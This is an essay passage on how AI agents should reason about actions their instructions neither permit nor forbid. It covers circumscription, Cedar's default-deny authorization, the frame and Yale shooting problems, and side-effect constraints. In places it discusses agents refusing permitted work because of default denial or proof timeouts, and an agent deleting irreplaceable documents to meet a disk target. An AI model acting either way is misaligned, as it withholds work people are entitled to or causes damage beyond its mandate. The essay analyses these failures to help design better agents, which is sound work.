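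If the classes are fixed, John is blacklisted in some minimal models and not in others, so the program can't conclude that he has access. It can derive only that staff who aren't blacklisted have access and that users who aren't staff don't.

The first result is the same mistake as the one about the legal hold, but in a policy whose most general default is a denial. The paper leaves the choice between fixed and varying classes to the application. Fixing the class is again safer, and looking John up is better still.

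### A request that no rule describes

Suppose a user who isn't blacklisted asks to delete a project file. Both defaults in the project-files policy are about reading, so neither applies. Nothing is abnormal whether the request is granted, denied or left undecided. All three outcomes occur in minimal models, so circumscription doesn't settle the request. The policy is closed only for the requests that its default denial covers.

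We can close the policy completely by adding the default "the decision on a request is normally 'deny'". Every user request is a request, so specificity gives this default the lowest priority, and more specific defaults override it. The default "the decision on a request is normally 'grant'" would also get the lowest priority, but it would make the policy open. Someone still has to choose between the two, because specificity only determines which defaults override them.

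A system can also handle such requests outside the logic by carrying out only those it can prove are granted. It would refuse the deletion because it has no proof either way. *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching* (2015) similarly adds default decisions to a set of authorization rules. An administrator can set a default for a particular person, a particular object, a type of object and the whole system. The model checks them in that order and uses the first it finds. The system-wide default is required because some requests would otherwise get no decision. This order isn't based on specificity. If a trusted employee has a lenient default and a sensitive file has a strict one, the employee's default applies.

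The engineering principle behind default denial is older than circumscription. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called it "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should refuse access unless some condition grants it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to list a permission, someone can't do their job, and she soon hears about it. When access is allowed by default, a forgotten prohibition lets someone do things they shouldn't, and this may go unnoticed. The argument doesn't depend on what the administrator meant by leaving something out.

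### Cedar

Cedar is an authorization language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which uses it at scale. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at AWS, illustrate it in *Cedar* with an application for to-do lists. Each policy permits or forbids an action and specifies who is acting and what they are acting on. It can also add conditions. One policy permits every user to create a list, and another forbids interns from creating one. When Aaron, an intern, tries to create a list, both policies match and Cedar denies the request.

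In general, Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does. It therefore denies anything that no policy mentions. Cedar's documentation calls this an implicit deny, as opposed to the explicit deny that Aaron gets. An application can tell the two apart because Cedar's response lists the policies that determined the decision. According to Cedar's description of its algorithm, this list is empty when no policy matched.

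Suppose a designer gives our agent two policies, one permitting it to delete temporary files and one forbidding it to touch the archive. Under a blunt default-deny reading, Cedar denies both emailing the client and reading the configuration file, with an empty list in each case. Someone can add a policy for the configuration file, but Cedar won't infer one from the permission to delete. It does handle temporary files that turn out to be inside the archive, since both policies match and the ban overrides the permission.

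An error can cause Cedar to allow a request that one of its policies was meant to refuse. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that if evaluating a policy produces an error, Cedar ignores that policy. If this happens to the ban on interns, only the permission for all users is left, and Aaron can create his list. Cedar does report which policies failed, and its validator can catch most such errors in advance.

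### Cedar's rule as prioritized circumscription

Logic programs connect Cedar to circumscription. A logic program is stratified if we can sort its predicates into layers so that the rules for each predicate refer only to predicates in its own layer or lower ones, and apply "not" only to predicates in lower layers. Gelfond and Lifschitz, drawing on work by Teodor Przymusinski, say that a stratified program without functions is equivalent to a prioritized circumscription that minimizes every predicate, starting with the lowest layer, provided that different names stand for different things.

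For a request r, let permit(r) mean that some permit policy matches it, and forbid(r) that some forbid policy does. Cedar's rule is then

permit(r) ∧ ¬forbid(r) → allow(r).

We put "permit" and "forbid" in the first layer and "allow" in the second, because the rule for "allow" applies "not" to "forbid".

Suppose a permit policy matches request r and no forbid policy does. In ordinary logic, the rule then amounts to "forbid(r) or allow(r)". Minimizing all the predicates equally would give two minimal models, one in which r is allowed and one with a prohibition that nobody wrote. Minimizing "forbid" first removes the second model, so r is allowed. If a forbid policy does match, forbid(r) is a given fact and the rule no longer requires allow(r), so minimization makes allow(r) false, as it does when no policy matches.

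Cedar treats both the list of permissions and the list of prohibitions as complete. When the agent did this under the closed-world assumption, it reached a contradiction, because it also believed that every action was either permitted or forbidden. Cedar avoids this by using a separate predicate for the final decision, so the decision is "deny" even though the email is on neither list.

This case is easy because every predicate is minimized, no "or" is left undecided, and there is only one minimal model once we have the facts about a request. The application supplies those facts, which cover the relevant people and files. We can look up whether Aaron is an intern, so we don't need to assume anything about him.

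General circumscription doesn't always translate into a stratified program. Gelfond and Lifschitz give a method that, when it works, turns n clauses into at most (n² + n)/2 rules. It works for their example, in which penguins are a subclass of birds. It fails if the two classes only overlap and their defaults rank equally, because an animal in both classes must be an exception to one default or the other, and neither exception belongs in a lower layer.

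The method also can't handle fixed predicates, which we needed for John and for the legal hold. In the 2009 paper, Bonatti and colleagues use a standard way to replace a fixed class with minimized ones. They add a second class for everything outside the first and minimize both. Removing something from one class adds it to the other, so no change counts as an improvement and the original class stays as it was. (This is why the agent got no answer when it minimized permissions and prohibitions together.) But everything is now in one class or the other, with equal priority, so we again have an "or" that no layering can resolve.

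### Why minimal models are hard to compute

To show that an agent can't rule out permission to email the client, a program has to find a minimal model in which emailing is permitted. It searches for a model with that permission and, for each one it finds, runs a second search to check that no smaller model exists. With 30 open yes-or-no questions, there are more than a billion combinations of answers to consider.

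As Bonatti and colleagues note in their paper on EL, Eiter and Gottlob proved that deciding whether a statement is true in all minimal models is hard for the complexity class Π₂ᵖ, even without quantifiers. Problems in this class involve a search within a search, and computer scientists generally believe that no fast method solves all of them.

Statements in description logics can also cover people and files that nobody has named, which makes the models larger. The 2009 paper measures the difficulty using oracles, imaginary subroutines that answer any question of a certain kind in one step. NP is the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. NExp is the corresponding class for solutions that may be exponentially long.

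If the policy minimizes and fixes only classes, the problem is complete for NExp with an NP oracle. A program can solve it by guessing an exponentially large model and using the oracle to check whether a smaller one exists. In one of the logics, the model may need up to 2²ⁿ individuals, where n is the combined length of the axioms, the facts and the question. When n is 20, that is about a trillion, though most policies will need far fewer.

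If a constant limits how many classes the policy minimizes or fixes, the problem drops to NP with a NExp oracle. The program makes only a short guess, and the oracle does the exponentially long work. Researchers believe this complexity class is much less powerful than the one for the unlimited case, so a policy with a few defaults should be easier to compute with than one that keeps adding them.

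In the 2009 paper, fixing a single relation is enough to make the problem undecidable, so no program can solve every case. We can fix a class without this problem, such as the files under legal hold, but not a relation such as "owns" or "reports to". We therefore can't always follow the advice to fix any facts that the agent shouldn't assume away, at least when the agent reasons about an open-ended world instead of a finite list.

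### Cheaper cases

The problem is easier in simpler description logics. In the 2011 article, limiting the axioms to a family called DL-Lite lowers the problem's complexity to about Π₂ᵖ in almost all cases. EL, another simple logic, needs further restrictions to reach that level.

Bonatti and colleagues show that a program can compute the answers in polynomial time for one restricted form of EL if all classes are fixed. If all classes may vary, the same task is as hard as the hardest problems in Π₂ᵖ. The fixed case is fast because its defaults can't interfere with each other, but that also makes it too weak for the project-files policy, in which the staff default has to override the user default.

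Newer work measures how the difficulty of computing answers grows when the rules stay the same and only the data increases. This measure is more useful for an agent whose policy rarely changes but whose files change all the time. *Querying Circumscribed Description Logic Knowledge Bases* (Lutz, Manière and Nolte, 2023) studies database-style questions and proves that, for a range of description logics, a program can always answer them as long as the policy minimizes and fixes only classes. When only the data grows, the difficulty rises to Π₂ᵖ in the more expressive logics, even if the policy minimizes just one class.

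In some versions of DL-Lite, the simplest questions, whether a named thing belongs to a named class, can be answered in time polynomial in the amount of data. "Is this request granted?" can be such a question. If the application has already sorted requests into classes such as "staff request", the project-files policy can be written in one of these versions.

The same paper has an example of what the extra computation makes possible. A database lists two nonprofit organizations, Greenpeace and the WWF, and its rules imply that neither is rich. Another rule implies that Harvard belongs to a rich nonprofit. This is a contradiction under a strict closed-world assumption, but under circumscription it implies that a nonprofit is missing from the list.

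Computing answers can become impractical when the rules are more expressive. *Adding Circumscription to Decidable Fragments of First-Order Logic* (Lutz and Manière, 2024) compares two larger fragments. For sentences with only two variables, reasoning with circumscription is no harder than in a standard description logic. For the guarded fragment, which restricts how sentences may use quantifiers, the time can grow as a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height increases with the input.

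Minimizing everything removes the need to decide what varies, but *Minimal Model Reasoning in Description Logics* (Di Stefano, Manière and colleagues, 2025) shows that it makes reasoning undecidable even in EL, where ordinary reasoning is fast. The proof uses rules that keep requiring new, unnamed things to exist. If the rules can't feed back into themselves in this way, the problem becomes decidable, though it still takes a lot of computation. Cedar's rule also minimizes everything, but it works on a finite set of known people and files, so it never requires new ones.

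### Ordinary logic and existing solvers

We can use an ordinary theorem prover on a circumscription if we can rewrite it as a first-order sentence. This is possible, for instance, when all the quantifiers in the facts are "there is" and come at the front. But it is impossible for McCarthy's "above", which depends on a chain of blocks, because no first-order sentence can express "a chain of some finite length".

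The agent's rule that permission extends to required steps has the same structure. If no task takes more than five steps, we can write out all the possibilities, but without such a limit there is no first-order equivalent. There is also no general method for telling which sets of rules have one. This hardly matters for a finite list of actions, because a program can follow the chain from each permitted action to the steps it requires until it finds nothing new.

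Existing solvers also rely on finite lists. Wan and colleagues built one called cfo2lp, which translates circumscription into answer set programming, a form of logic programming with well-developed search tools. The translation roughly doubles the size of the formula, or makes it about k + 1 times as large if there are k levels of priority. They compared cfo2lp with circ2dlp, an earlier solver for circumscription without quantifiers, and metasp, a more general tool, on diagnosing faulty circuits and on a version of the stable marriage problem. cfo2lp could find all the solutions over finite structures. The translation takes little computation, but the search that follows can still take exponential time.

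### Checking each action as the agent proposes it

Cedar's guide says an application should check whether a request is authorized before carrying out an operation. An agent could do the same before each action, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the same default denial in Amazon's platform for AI agents. Such a check has to be fast. Cutler and colleagues prove that Cedar always reaches a decision, and in their tests on three example applications it was about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, two competing languages. Cedar's own developers produced these figures, but the speed is plausible because policies have no general loops and most operations take constant time.

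A checker based on unrestricted circumscription isn't guaranteed to answer in time, or at all, so the designer has to decide what the agent does while it waits. If the agent holds off until it has a proof, that adds a second default denial, caused by the time limit rather than the minimized predicates. The agent might refuse to send an email that the policy permits, just because the proof takes too long.

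A more practical approach is for designers to work out the consequences of the defaults when they write the policy, compile them into layered rules where possible, and leave only lookups for the moment of action. Cedar has tools for this kind of preparation. In one example, someone tries to merge the ban on interns into the general permission to create lists, and Cedar's analysis shows that the new version also stops interns from seeing the lists they own. Questions like this took an average of 75 milliseconds to encode and solve.

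The lookups themselves can't be done in advance, because a new fact can cancel an earlier permission. If John is blacklisted at noon, he loses the access he had at eleven. Similarly, a file may come under legal hold while the agent is working through a list of deletions, so the agent has to check each file just before deleting it.

The designer also has to choose the vocabulary beforehand. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, a schema fixes the kinds of people, actions and resources that Cedar policies may refer to. If the schema has an action for sending email but doesn't distinguish clients from colleagues, any policy that forbids the agent to email the client also forbids it to email its supervisor.

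## What does the rule say about side effects the task never mentions?

Suppose the client receives a nightly report that the instruction to delete the temporary files doesn't mention. The agent could predict that deleting the files won't change the report. It could also accept a constraint that it must not change the report. McCarthy designed circumscription to justify such predictions, as part of his answer to the frame problem.

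Neither claim follows from the other. The deletion might break the report even though the agent ought to leave the report alone, or it might leave the report intact even though nobody would have minded losing it. When the agent minimizes changes by circumscription, it compares ways the world could be, given what it does, whereas obeying a constraint involves comparing the actions it could take.

An agent that uses both the default prediction and the constraint can break the constraint without knowing it. Suppose the program that writes the report reads one of the temporary files, and the agent doesn't know this. Nothing the agent knows implies that deleting the files will change the report, so it concludes that the report won't change and that the deletion obeys the constraint. It then deletes the files. The default prediction makes the constraint useless against any effect the agent doesn't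 know about. This is the same mistake as assuming that no file is under legal hold.

### The persistence axiom

McCarthy's 1986 paper turns the prediction into a single axiom about situations and events. A situation is a stretch of time during which no fact changes, and an event leads from one situation to the next. Write T(f, s) for "fact f is true in situation s" and Result(e, s) for the situation that follows when event e happens in s. For all facts, events and situations:

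T(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → T(f, Result(e, s))

A fact that is true before an event is still true afterwards, unless that fact is abnormal with respect to that event in that situation. If John is awake and eats breakfast, he is still awake, because no axiom makes being awake abnormal with respect to eating breakfast. Going to sleep does need such an axiom. Minimizing the abnormality predicate, ab, is supposed to ensure that events change only what the other axioms specify, which would replace thousands of separate rules about what each event leaves unchanged.

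### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the axiom on a very short story, now called the Yale shooting problem after their university. A man, whom later authors named Fred, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots him. Besides the persistence axiom, there are three others:

- Fred is alive at the start.
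- After a loading, the gun is loaded.
- If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, Fred is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to his being alive.

No axiom mentions any effect of waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and Fred should die. But there is also a minimal model in which the gun unloads itself during the wait:

| | Intended model | Other minimal model |
|---|---|---|
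| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| What is abnormal | "alive", when someone shoots | "loaded", when someone waits |

Considering only the situations in the story, each of the two models contains one abnormality. The gun is loaded before the wait. If it is still loaded afterwards, the shooting is abnormal with respect to "alive", and if it isn't, the wait is abnormal with respect to "loaded". Every model therefore contains at least one of these abnormalities, so a model that contains only one of them is minimal. The two models contain different abnormalities, so neither is smaller than the other.

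The agent can conclude that Fred is alive until the shot, but it can't tell whether the gun is loaded by then or whether he survives. *A Circumscriptive Theorem Prover* (Ginsberg, 1988) describes a program that confirmed this on a version in which the gun is loaded from the start. The program could prove neither that Fred was alive after the shot nor that he wasn't, and it took about a second on a computer of the time.

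The result resembles the one about Nixon, except that nearly everyone prefers the same answer here, while the facts about Nixon gave us no reason to prefer either. The conflict is also odd because the story has only one default, that facts persist. Hanks and McDermott explain it by the order in which we apply that default. If we work forwards in time, we assume that the wait is normal, so the gun stays loaded and the shooting has to be abnormal. If we work backwards, we assume that the shooting is normal, so the gun can't have been loaded and the wait has to be abnormal. Circumscription gives us no way to choose between these directions.

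### What Hanks and McDermott concluded

They found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own non-monotonic logic, and also when they replaced situations with a different representation of time. They concluded that all three logics were inherently unable to represent this kind of default reasoning. We want the model in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, and they saw no way to express that by comparing sets of abnormalities.

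They also objected to the repairs that other researchers were already proposing. The original hope was that one simple addition to logic would minimize things in the right way for any subject. If we have to find a special ordering for reasoning about time, and another for the next subject, the ordering is the real theory. We would be choosing the circumscription axiom because it gives the answers we already wanted, so it couldn't justify those answers.

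McCarthy replied in January 1986, in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*. He agreed that the problem was important but was surprised that the original paper drew such general conclusions from so little evidence. In his view, showing that logic could never handle such cases would require finding a general property that this reasoning has and logical systems lack. Researchers had found such a property once before, when they noticed that everyday reasoning is non-monotonic while all existing logics were monotonic. He had not given up on ordinary circumscription and thought that different axioms might solve the problem, such as ones that treat causes as things.

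McCarthy also rejected the idea that circumscription needs a unique minimal model. If Republicans are normally conservative and Quakers normally affirm instead of swearing oaths, the same circumscription that leaves open whether Nixon is a pacifist still implies that he is conservative and affirms. This is a good defence in Nixon's case but not in Fred's, and McCarthy admitted that his method did not always do what he wanted.

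### Keeping the gun loaded

The best-known repairs each change a different part of the circumscription policy: the order of minimization, what we minimize, or what may vary.

One repair minimizes earlier abnormalities before later ones. Yoav Shoham built a logic around this idea, and Lifschitz's "pointwise" circumscription minimizes a predicate one case at a time, in an order the user can specify. The wait comes before the shot, so we compare the two models on the wait first. Only the intended model has no abnormality there, so we prefer it whatever happens later.

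This works for predicting the future but can go wrong when we explain the past. Suppose the agent saves a file on Monday and finds it gone on Wednesday. If changes have to happen as late as possible, the agent concludes that the file disappeared on Tuesday night, even though it has no evidence for this. McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, accepted giving priority to earlier actions as a temporary measure, but wanted something more general because we sometimes reason from the present to the past.

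He explains the difficulty with an example from Lifschitz. A program first tries to put block A on block B, then to put B on block C. Each move normally works, but the program can't move a block that has another on top of it, so we expect the first move to succeed and the second to fail. Yet in another minimal model, the first move fails for no reason and the second succeeds. "If the first move succeeds, the second fails" is logically equivalent to "the two moves don't both succeed", in which the moves are interchangeable. Since circumscription gives the same result for logically equivalent axioms, it can't determine which move prevents the other. We have to add this information, either as a priority or in a notation for causes.

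Lifschitz took the second route, and McCarthy added Lifschitz's causality axioms for the shooting problem as an appendix to *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987). In a simplified version, we state that loading causes the gun to be loaded, that shooting causes death if the gun is loaded, and that a fact changes only if some event causes the change. We then minimize "causes" instead of ab.

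For the gun to unload itself, waiting would have to cause unloading, and that would add a cause to the list. Fred's death adds nothing, because "shooting causes death if the gun is loaded" is on the list whether or not the gun is loaded when someone shoots. The intended model therefore has strictly fewer causes. The unloading is ruled out because nothing would have caused it, which is a better reason than the order of events. But someone has to state the effects as causes, and a missing cause still leads to a wrong prediction. If nobody has told the agent that deleting a temporary file can break the nightly report, it will conclude that the report is safe.

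Baker's *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus*, revised from a 1989 conference paper, was one of a series of replies to Hanks and McDermott. Normally, we let the facts in each situation vary while we minimize ab. Baker's repair still minimizes ab, but it holds those facts fixed and varies the function Result, which determines the situation an event leads to. He also assumes that a situation exists for every possible combination of facts, even if the story never reaches it.

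In the model where the gun unloads itself during the wait, Baker's assumption still guarantees a situation in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. Shooting is already abnormal in that situation, even if nobody ever shoots there. If we change the model so that the wait leads to that situation, the wait is no longer abnormal, and the shot kills Fred without adding a new abnormality. The changed model has fewer abnormalities, so the original model is not minimal.

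In 1987 Andrew Haas proposed an alternative to minimization, which is to state which actions could have produced each kind of change. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* develops this approach further. If a gun becomes unloaded only when someone fires or unloads it, ordinary logic implies that it is still loaded after the wait. This requires a complete list of the ways a gun can become unloaded, so whoever writes the axioms makes the closed-world assumption by hand. The same work points out that other people may move your possessions while you consult a phone book.

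Counting abnormalities would not help, because each model has one. *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions*, a 2021 thesis inspired by circumscription, uses counting for a different purpose. An agent ranks how plausible situations are by the number of abnormalities they contain, and if an observation rules out the most plausible ones, it turns to the next most plausible.

In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (October 1986), McCarthy wrote that his group alone had already produced two formalisms that solved the problem. So Hanks and McDermott were too pessimistic about what logic could express. Their other complaint still seems right to me. Each repair gives the expected answer because someone already knew that answer and chose a suitable order, predicate or function.

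### McDermott's wider critique

By then McDermott had turned against a much larger programme that he had once supported. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) traces it to Patrick Hayes's 1978 proposal to write down common-sense knowledge in first-order logic, independently of any program that would use it. The plan makes sense if much of thinking is deduction from what we know, but McDermott came to doubt this. For example, if you see an empty soda cup and work out how it came to be empty, your explanation doesn't follow deductively from what you saw. He didn't think non-monotonic logic filled this gap, partly because of the shooting problem and partly because its conclusions can be uncomputable.

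McCarthy concedes in his notes that explaining the cup takes more than deduction, but he insists that deduction is an essential part of it. Similarly, he says that we do something very like proving that a plan will work within a simplified description of the situation, but that we need other kinds of reasoning to choose that description and to decide that it fits the world well enough. This seems fair, but it means that a proof that the report will survive is only as good as the description it relies on, which may have left out the program that writes the report.

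Bobrow and Stefik (1987) replied in *Searching Beyond Reason* that McDermott had not gone far enough in describing the problems with logic, though others thought he had gone too far.

Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with the critique but offered a way to keep defaults. He argued that reasoning is something an agent does, so we should judge whether an inference is rational by what the agent wants as well as what it believes. On this view, a default is a preference for making a particular assumption, so two agents with the same beliefs might reasonably make different assumptions.

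This fits the nightly report well. The agent can reasonably assume that the deletion won't affect the report if losing it would be a minor nuisance, but should check first if the client relies on it to pay salaries. The facts about the files are the same in both cases, and so are the minimal models.

### Planning without disturbing things

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) addresses the constraint directly. In one example, a user tells a software agent to reduce disk use below 90%, and it succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up. Weld and Etzioni let the user state two kinds of condition instead of giving the agent a full ranking of outcomes.

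A "dont-disturb" condition must never become false if it was true at the start. Let W₀ describe the world before the plan and Wⱼ the world after its j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every action j and every particular instance c of the condition C,

if c is true in W₀, then c is true in Wⱼ.

The agent therefore doesn't have to repair anything that was already wrong. If the condition is that nobody else can read a person's files, and one file is already readable, the agent may leave it readable but may not expose any others. One advantage is that such conditions can never contradict each other, since a plan that does nothing satisfies them all.

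Weld and Etzioni say that dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) would stop the agent from changing whether anything has property P. Taken literally, their definition gives this condition no effect, because a contradiction is never true at the start. Two separate conditions, one for P(x) and one for ¬P(x), do what they intended.

A "restore" condition is weaker than a "dont-disturb" condition. The agent may break it during the task but must put things back by the end, for example by compressing files again after searching them. The user's goal takes priority over restore conditions but not over dont-disturb conditions, so the agent should refuse a task that it can't do without disturbing something protected.

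Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks each of its effects against each dont-disturb condition. If it finds a conflict, there are four possible responses:

- **Disavow.** The effect was already true at the start, so the action can stay.
- **Confront.** The effect happens only under some circumstance, so the planner makes sure that the circumstance doesn't arise. If a delete command also removes linked files when a certain setting is on, the agent turns the setting off.
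- **Evade.** The planner does something else that keeps the condition true despite the effect.
- **Refuse.** The planner drops the action and looks for another way.

Suppose the condition is "every file is either on backup tape or still on the disk", and the planner considers deleting a paper that isn't on tape. The paper exists, so the planner can't disavow its disappearance. Deleting it always removes it, so the planner has no circumstance to confront. It can evade the conflict by copying the paper to tape first, or refuse to delete it.

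The planner protects only the conditions that someone has written down. This constrains its actions, as the nightly report requires, but it allows any side effect that those conditions don't rule out. A user could protect everything by writing a condition for every property, but then the planner would have to refuse almost every action.

Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that each action's description lists all its effects, including indirect ones. If the description of "delete" doesn't mention the nightly report, the planner finds no conflict with a condition that protects the report. Weld and Etzioni say the most important open question is how to weaken the first two assumptions.

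### Locked until the agent asks

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, made the opposite choice about what the task description leaves unsaid. They describe the world by a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean, and sort these into free, locked and unknown. The agent knows that it may change free features and must not change locked ones. It doesn't know whether the user would let it change the unknown features, so it treats them as locked until the user tells it otherwise.

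The agent then looks for the best policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each state of the world, that never enters a state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed. They write this as an optimization problem. Let x(s, a) be how often the agent expects to take action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less, and let r(s, a) be the reward for doing so. The agent chooses x to maximize

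Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to x(s, a) = 0 whenever s contains a forbidden change. Further equations ensure that the numbers fit how actions lead from one state to another.

In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and makes it dirty. Other routes involve opening a door, and the faster of these also involve moving one of two boxes. Nobody has told the robot whether any of this is acceptable. Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious for the user, so the robot first works out which answers could matter. It doesn't need to ask about a third box and a third door, because no best route would disturb them, whatever the user allowed.

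If the robot may ask about only k features, it chooses the set with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse the robot does than if it had asked about a different set of the same size, and the maximum is over everything the user might allow. This guards against choosing a question that looks promising but is worthless if the user says no.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated office of six by six squares with ten carpets placed at random. They ran 1,500 trials and kept the left column and top row free of carpets so that there was always at least one safe route. The method always found a best question, as exhaustive search did, but it was much faster as the number of features the robot could ask about grew. It beat a greedy method by the widest margin when the robot could ask about four features and ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about almost all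 the relevant features, the choice of method hardly mattered.

These results show that the robot can choose its questions efficiently. They don't show whether people are satisfied with what it does, because the user was simulated and every unknown feature was a carpet.

Without the guarantee of a safe route, the robot may have nothing useful left to do. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, notes that a robot could obey the rule simply by staying where it is, so the researchers also require it to reach the goal. If the robot can't do so by changing only free features, it asks as few questions as possible until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

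"Unknown means locked" forbids, by default, effects the task doesn't mention. If we used circumscription to minimize "free" instead, the agent would conclude that the user objects to dirty carpets and would have no reason to ask. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the agent acts as if the carpet were locked but still treats its status as unknown, so it can recognize a question worth asking.

The method can protect only the features on its list. The researchers mention that an open door may let the cat escape. If the list includes the door but not the cat, and the user says that the door may stay open, the method doesn't stop the agent from letting the cat out. Circumscribing "permitted" rules out even actions that nobody has named, but the method doesn't classify an unlisted feature as free, locked or unknown. Like Weld and Etzioni, Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete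 and correct model of how its actions affect the features.

### Penalties instead of prohibitions

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) distinguishes constraints like these from two other approaches, redesigning the agent's reward and penalizing departures from some baseline. A simple penalty gives the agent

reward − λ × (distance from the baseline),

where λ is a number that determines how much side effects count. Unlike a locked feature, a penalized one can change if the reward is large enough. If λ is too small, the agent ignores side effects, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing.

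*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) uses "side effects" only for those that would still occur if the agent found the best possible policy for the reward it was given. Better planning can't remove these effects, because the mistake is in the reward. If the reward counts only free disk space, even a perfect planner gains nothing by keeping the documents.

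The difference between prediction and constraint also matters when choosing a baseline. Suppose the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, and a colleague edits the archive while the agent is working. The agent could reduce its penalty by undoing her edits. We can avoid this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but the agent then has to predict that. If it can only presume that facts persist, it predicts that the archive would have stayed as it was, which is the first baseline again.

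### When the fewest changes are the wrong ones

Suppose the agent knows every effect of its actions and simply looks for the plan that changes least. Its task is to free some disk space, and the only file large enough to matter has no backup. It has two plans:

| Plan | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Delete the file | the disk |
| Copy the file to tape, then delete it | the disk and the tape |

The second plan changes everything the first plan changes, and more. So although the first plan destroys the only copy, it ranks higher whether we count the changes or compare them as sets, as circumscription does.

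Treating unknown features as locked doesn't help if the user has said that the file may be deleted but hasn't mentioned the tape. The agent then may not use the second plan until it asks about the tape. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the agent never asks, because copying the file takes time and earns no reward, so no best policy would use the tape even with permission. Weld and Etzioni's condition, that every file is on tape or still on the disk, gives the right answer because its author thought about what would be lost and was willing to use the tape to prevent the loss.

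We could instead add a feature for whether a copy of the contents exists anywhere. The first plan then changes the disk and destroys the contents, while the second changes the disk and the tape. Each makes two changes, and neither set contains the other, so the comparison now favours neither plan. To choose the backup, the agent also needs to know that losing the contents is worse than using some tape.

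## What could justify choosing denial over permission or a question?

An agent that minimizes permissions concludes that it may not email the client, while one that minimizes prohibitions concludes that it may. Both reason correctly from what they minimize, so a reason to prefer refusal has to come from outside the logic. Whether that reason is a good one depends on the purpose of the default.

### Seven uses of a default

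In the draft of his 1986 paper, McCarthy lists seven uses of non-monotonic reasoning, though he suspects seven is too many and hopes to condense them. The last column applies each use to the email.

| Use | McCarthy's illustration | What would support "don't send the email" |
|---|---|---|
| convention of communication | a customer ordering a bird cage must mention that the bird can't fly | the supervisor and the agent both understand that she mentions every email she wants |
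| convention of a database | certain predicates hold only where the database requires it | someone has declared the list of permitted actions complete |
| conjecture | a tool that is present works | evidence that she wouldn't want the email |
| policy | the meeting is on Wednesday unless someone decides otherwise | someone with the authority to do so has adopted the rule |
| rough probability | a bird almost certainly flies, unless it turns out to be a penguin | unrequested emails are almost never welcome |
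| reasoning about one's own knowledge | "If I had an elder brother, I'd know it" | the agent would know if she had agreed to the email |
| common-sense physics and psychology | a hungry person eats unless something prevents it | nothing, since this use only predicts what will happen |

Each of these except the last has a counterpart that supports sending the email. For example, the agent could equally reason that it would know if the supervisor objected to emails. So the list helps us see what kind of support to look for, but not which side has it.

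### The customer who didn't mention the penguin

Under the birdcage convention, the builder may assume that a bird can fly unless the customer says otherwise. The convention works even if most of the birds can't fly. Suppose 100 people order cages and 70 of them keep flightless birds. If everyone knows the convention, those 70 say that their birds can't fly, the builder correctly assumes that the other 30 customers' birds can, and everyone gets the right cage.

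Suppose half of the 70 customers with flightless birds have never heard of the convention. Then 65 customers say nothing, and 35 of them have flightless birds. The builder puts a top on all 65 cages and wastes more than half of the tops. When some customers don't know the convention, silence is only evidence that a bird can fly, and the builder also has to consider how many birds fly.

The judge would still side with the builder in all 35 cases, so the convention also determines who bears the loss from a misunderstanding. Relying on the convention is therefore fair only if the other party could be expected to know it. The supervisor's two sentences don't show that she knows any convention about unmentioned emails, and no judge has ruled on what her silence means.

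The example doesn't support a blanket default-deny reading either. The builder has to include a top that the customer never asked for, so here an unmentioned step is compulsory.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, McCarthy (1990) retells the story with a builder who learns that the bird is a penguin and no longer concludes that the cage should have a top. The builder needs the convention only for what he doesn't know. Similarly, if the agent has read a message in which the supervisor promises the client an update, it should consider that message along with her silence about the email.

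Linguists study conventions of this kind in ordinary conversation. *Non-monotonic reasoning in interpretation* describes how they use minimal models to explain conversational implicatures, the things a speaker conveys without stating them. Schulz's account of "You may take an apple or a pear" is an example, and there too the hearer needs grounds to assume that the speaker is competent and cooperative.

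### Guesses and policies

Without a shared convention, the agent can still guess, but it needs evidence, such as how the supervisor reacted to earlier emails. McCarthy sees nothing wrong with holding incompatible conjectures at once, and suggests using one to look for exceptions to the other. The agent could start from "she wouldn't mind" and then look for reasons this email might be different. Perhaps the client doesn't know that the company keeps copies of its files, or someone else usually handles the account.

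A policy needs authority rather than evidence. Doyle's rule about the Wednesday meeting, for instance, has to come from someone entitled to set the date. A company could likewise require approval for unlisted actions as a matter of policy, even if it would approve most of them.

An agent choosing a policy for itself has some reason to favour denial, because it needs nobody's authority to refrain from sending an email but does need the company's authority to write to a client in the company's name. Refraining can still mean failing at the job, however, as when the agent has been told to delete files and the unmentioned action is reading the configuration file to find out which ones.

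### Is whatever isn't forbidden permitted?

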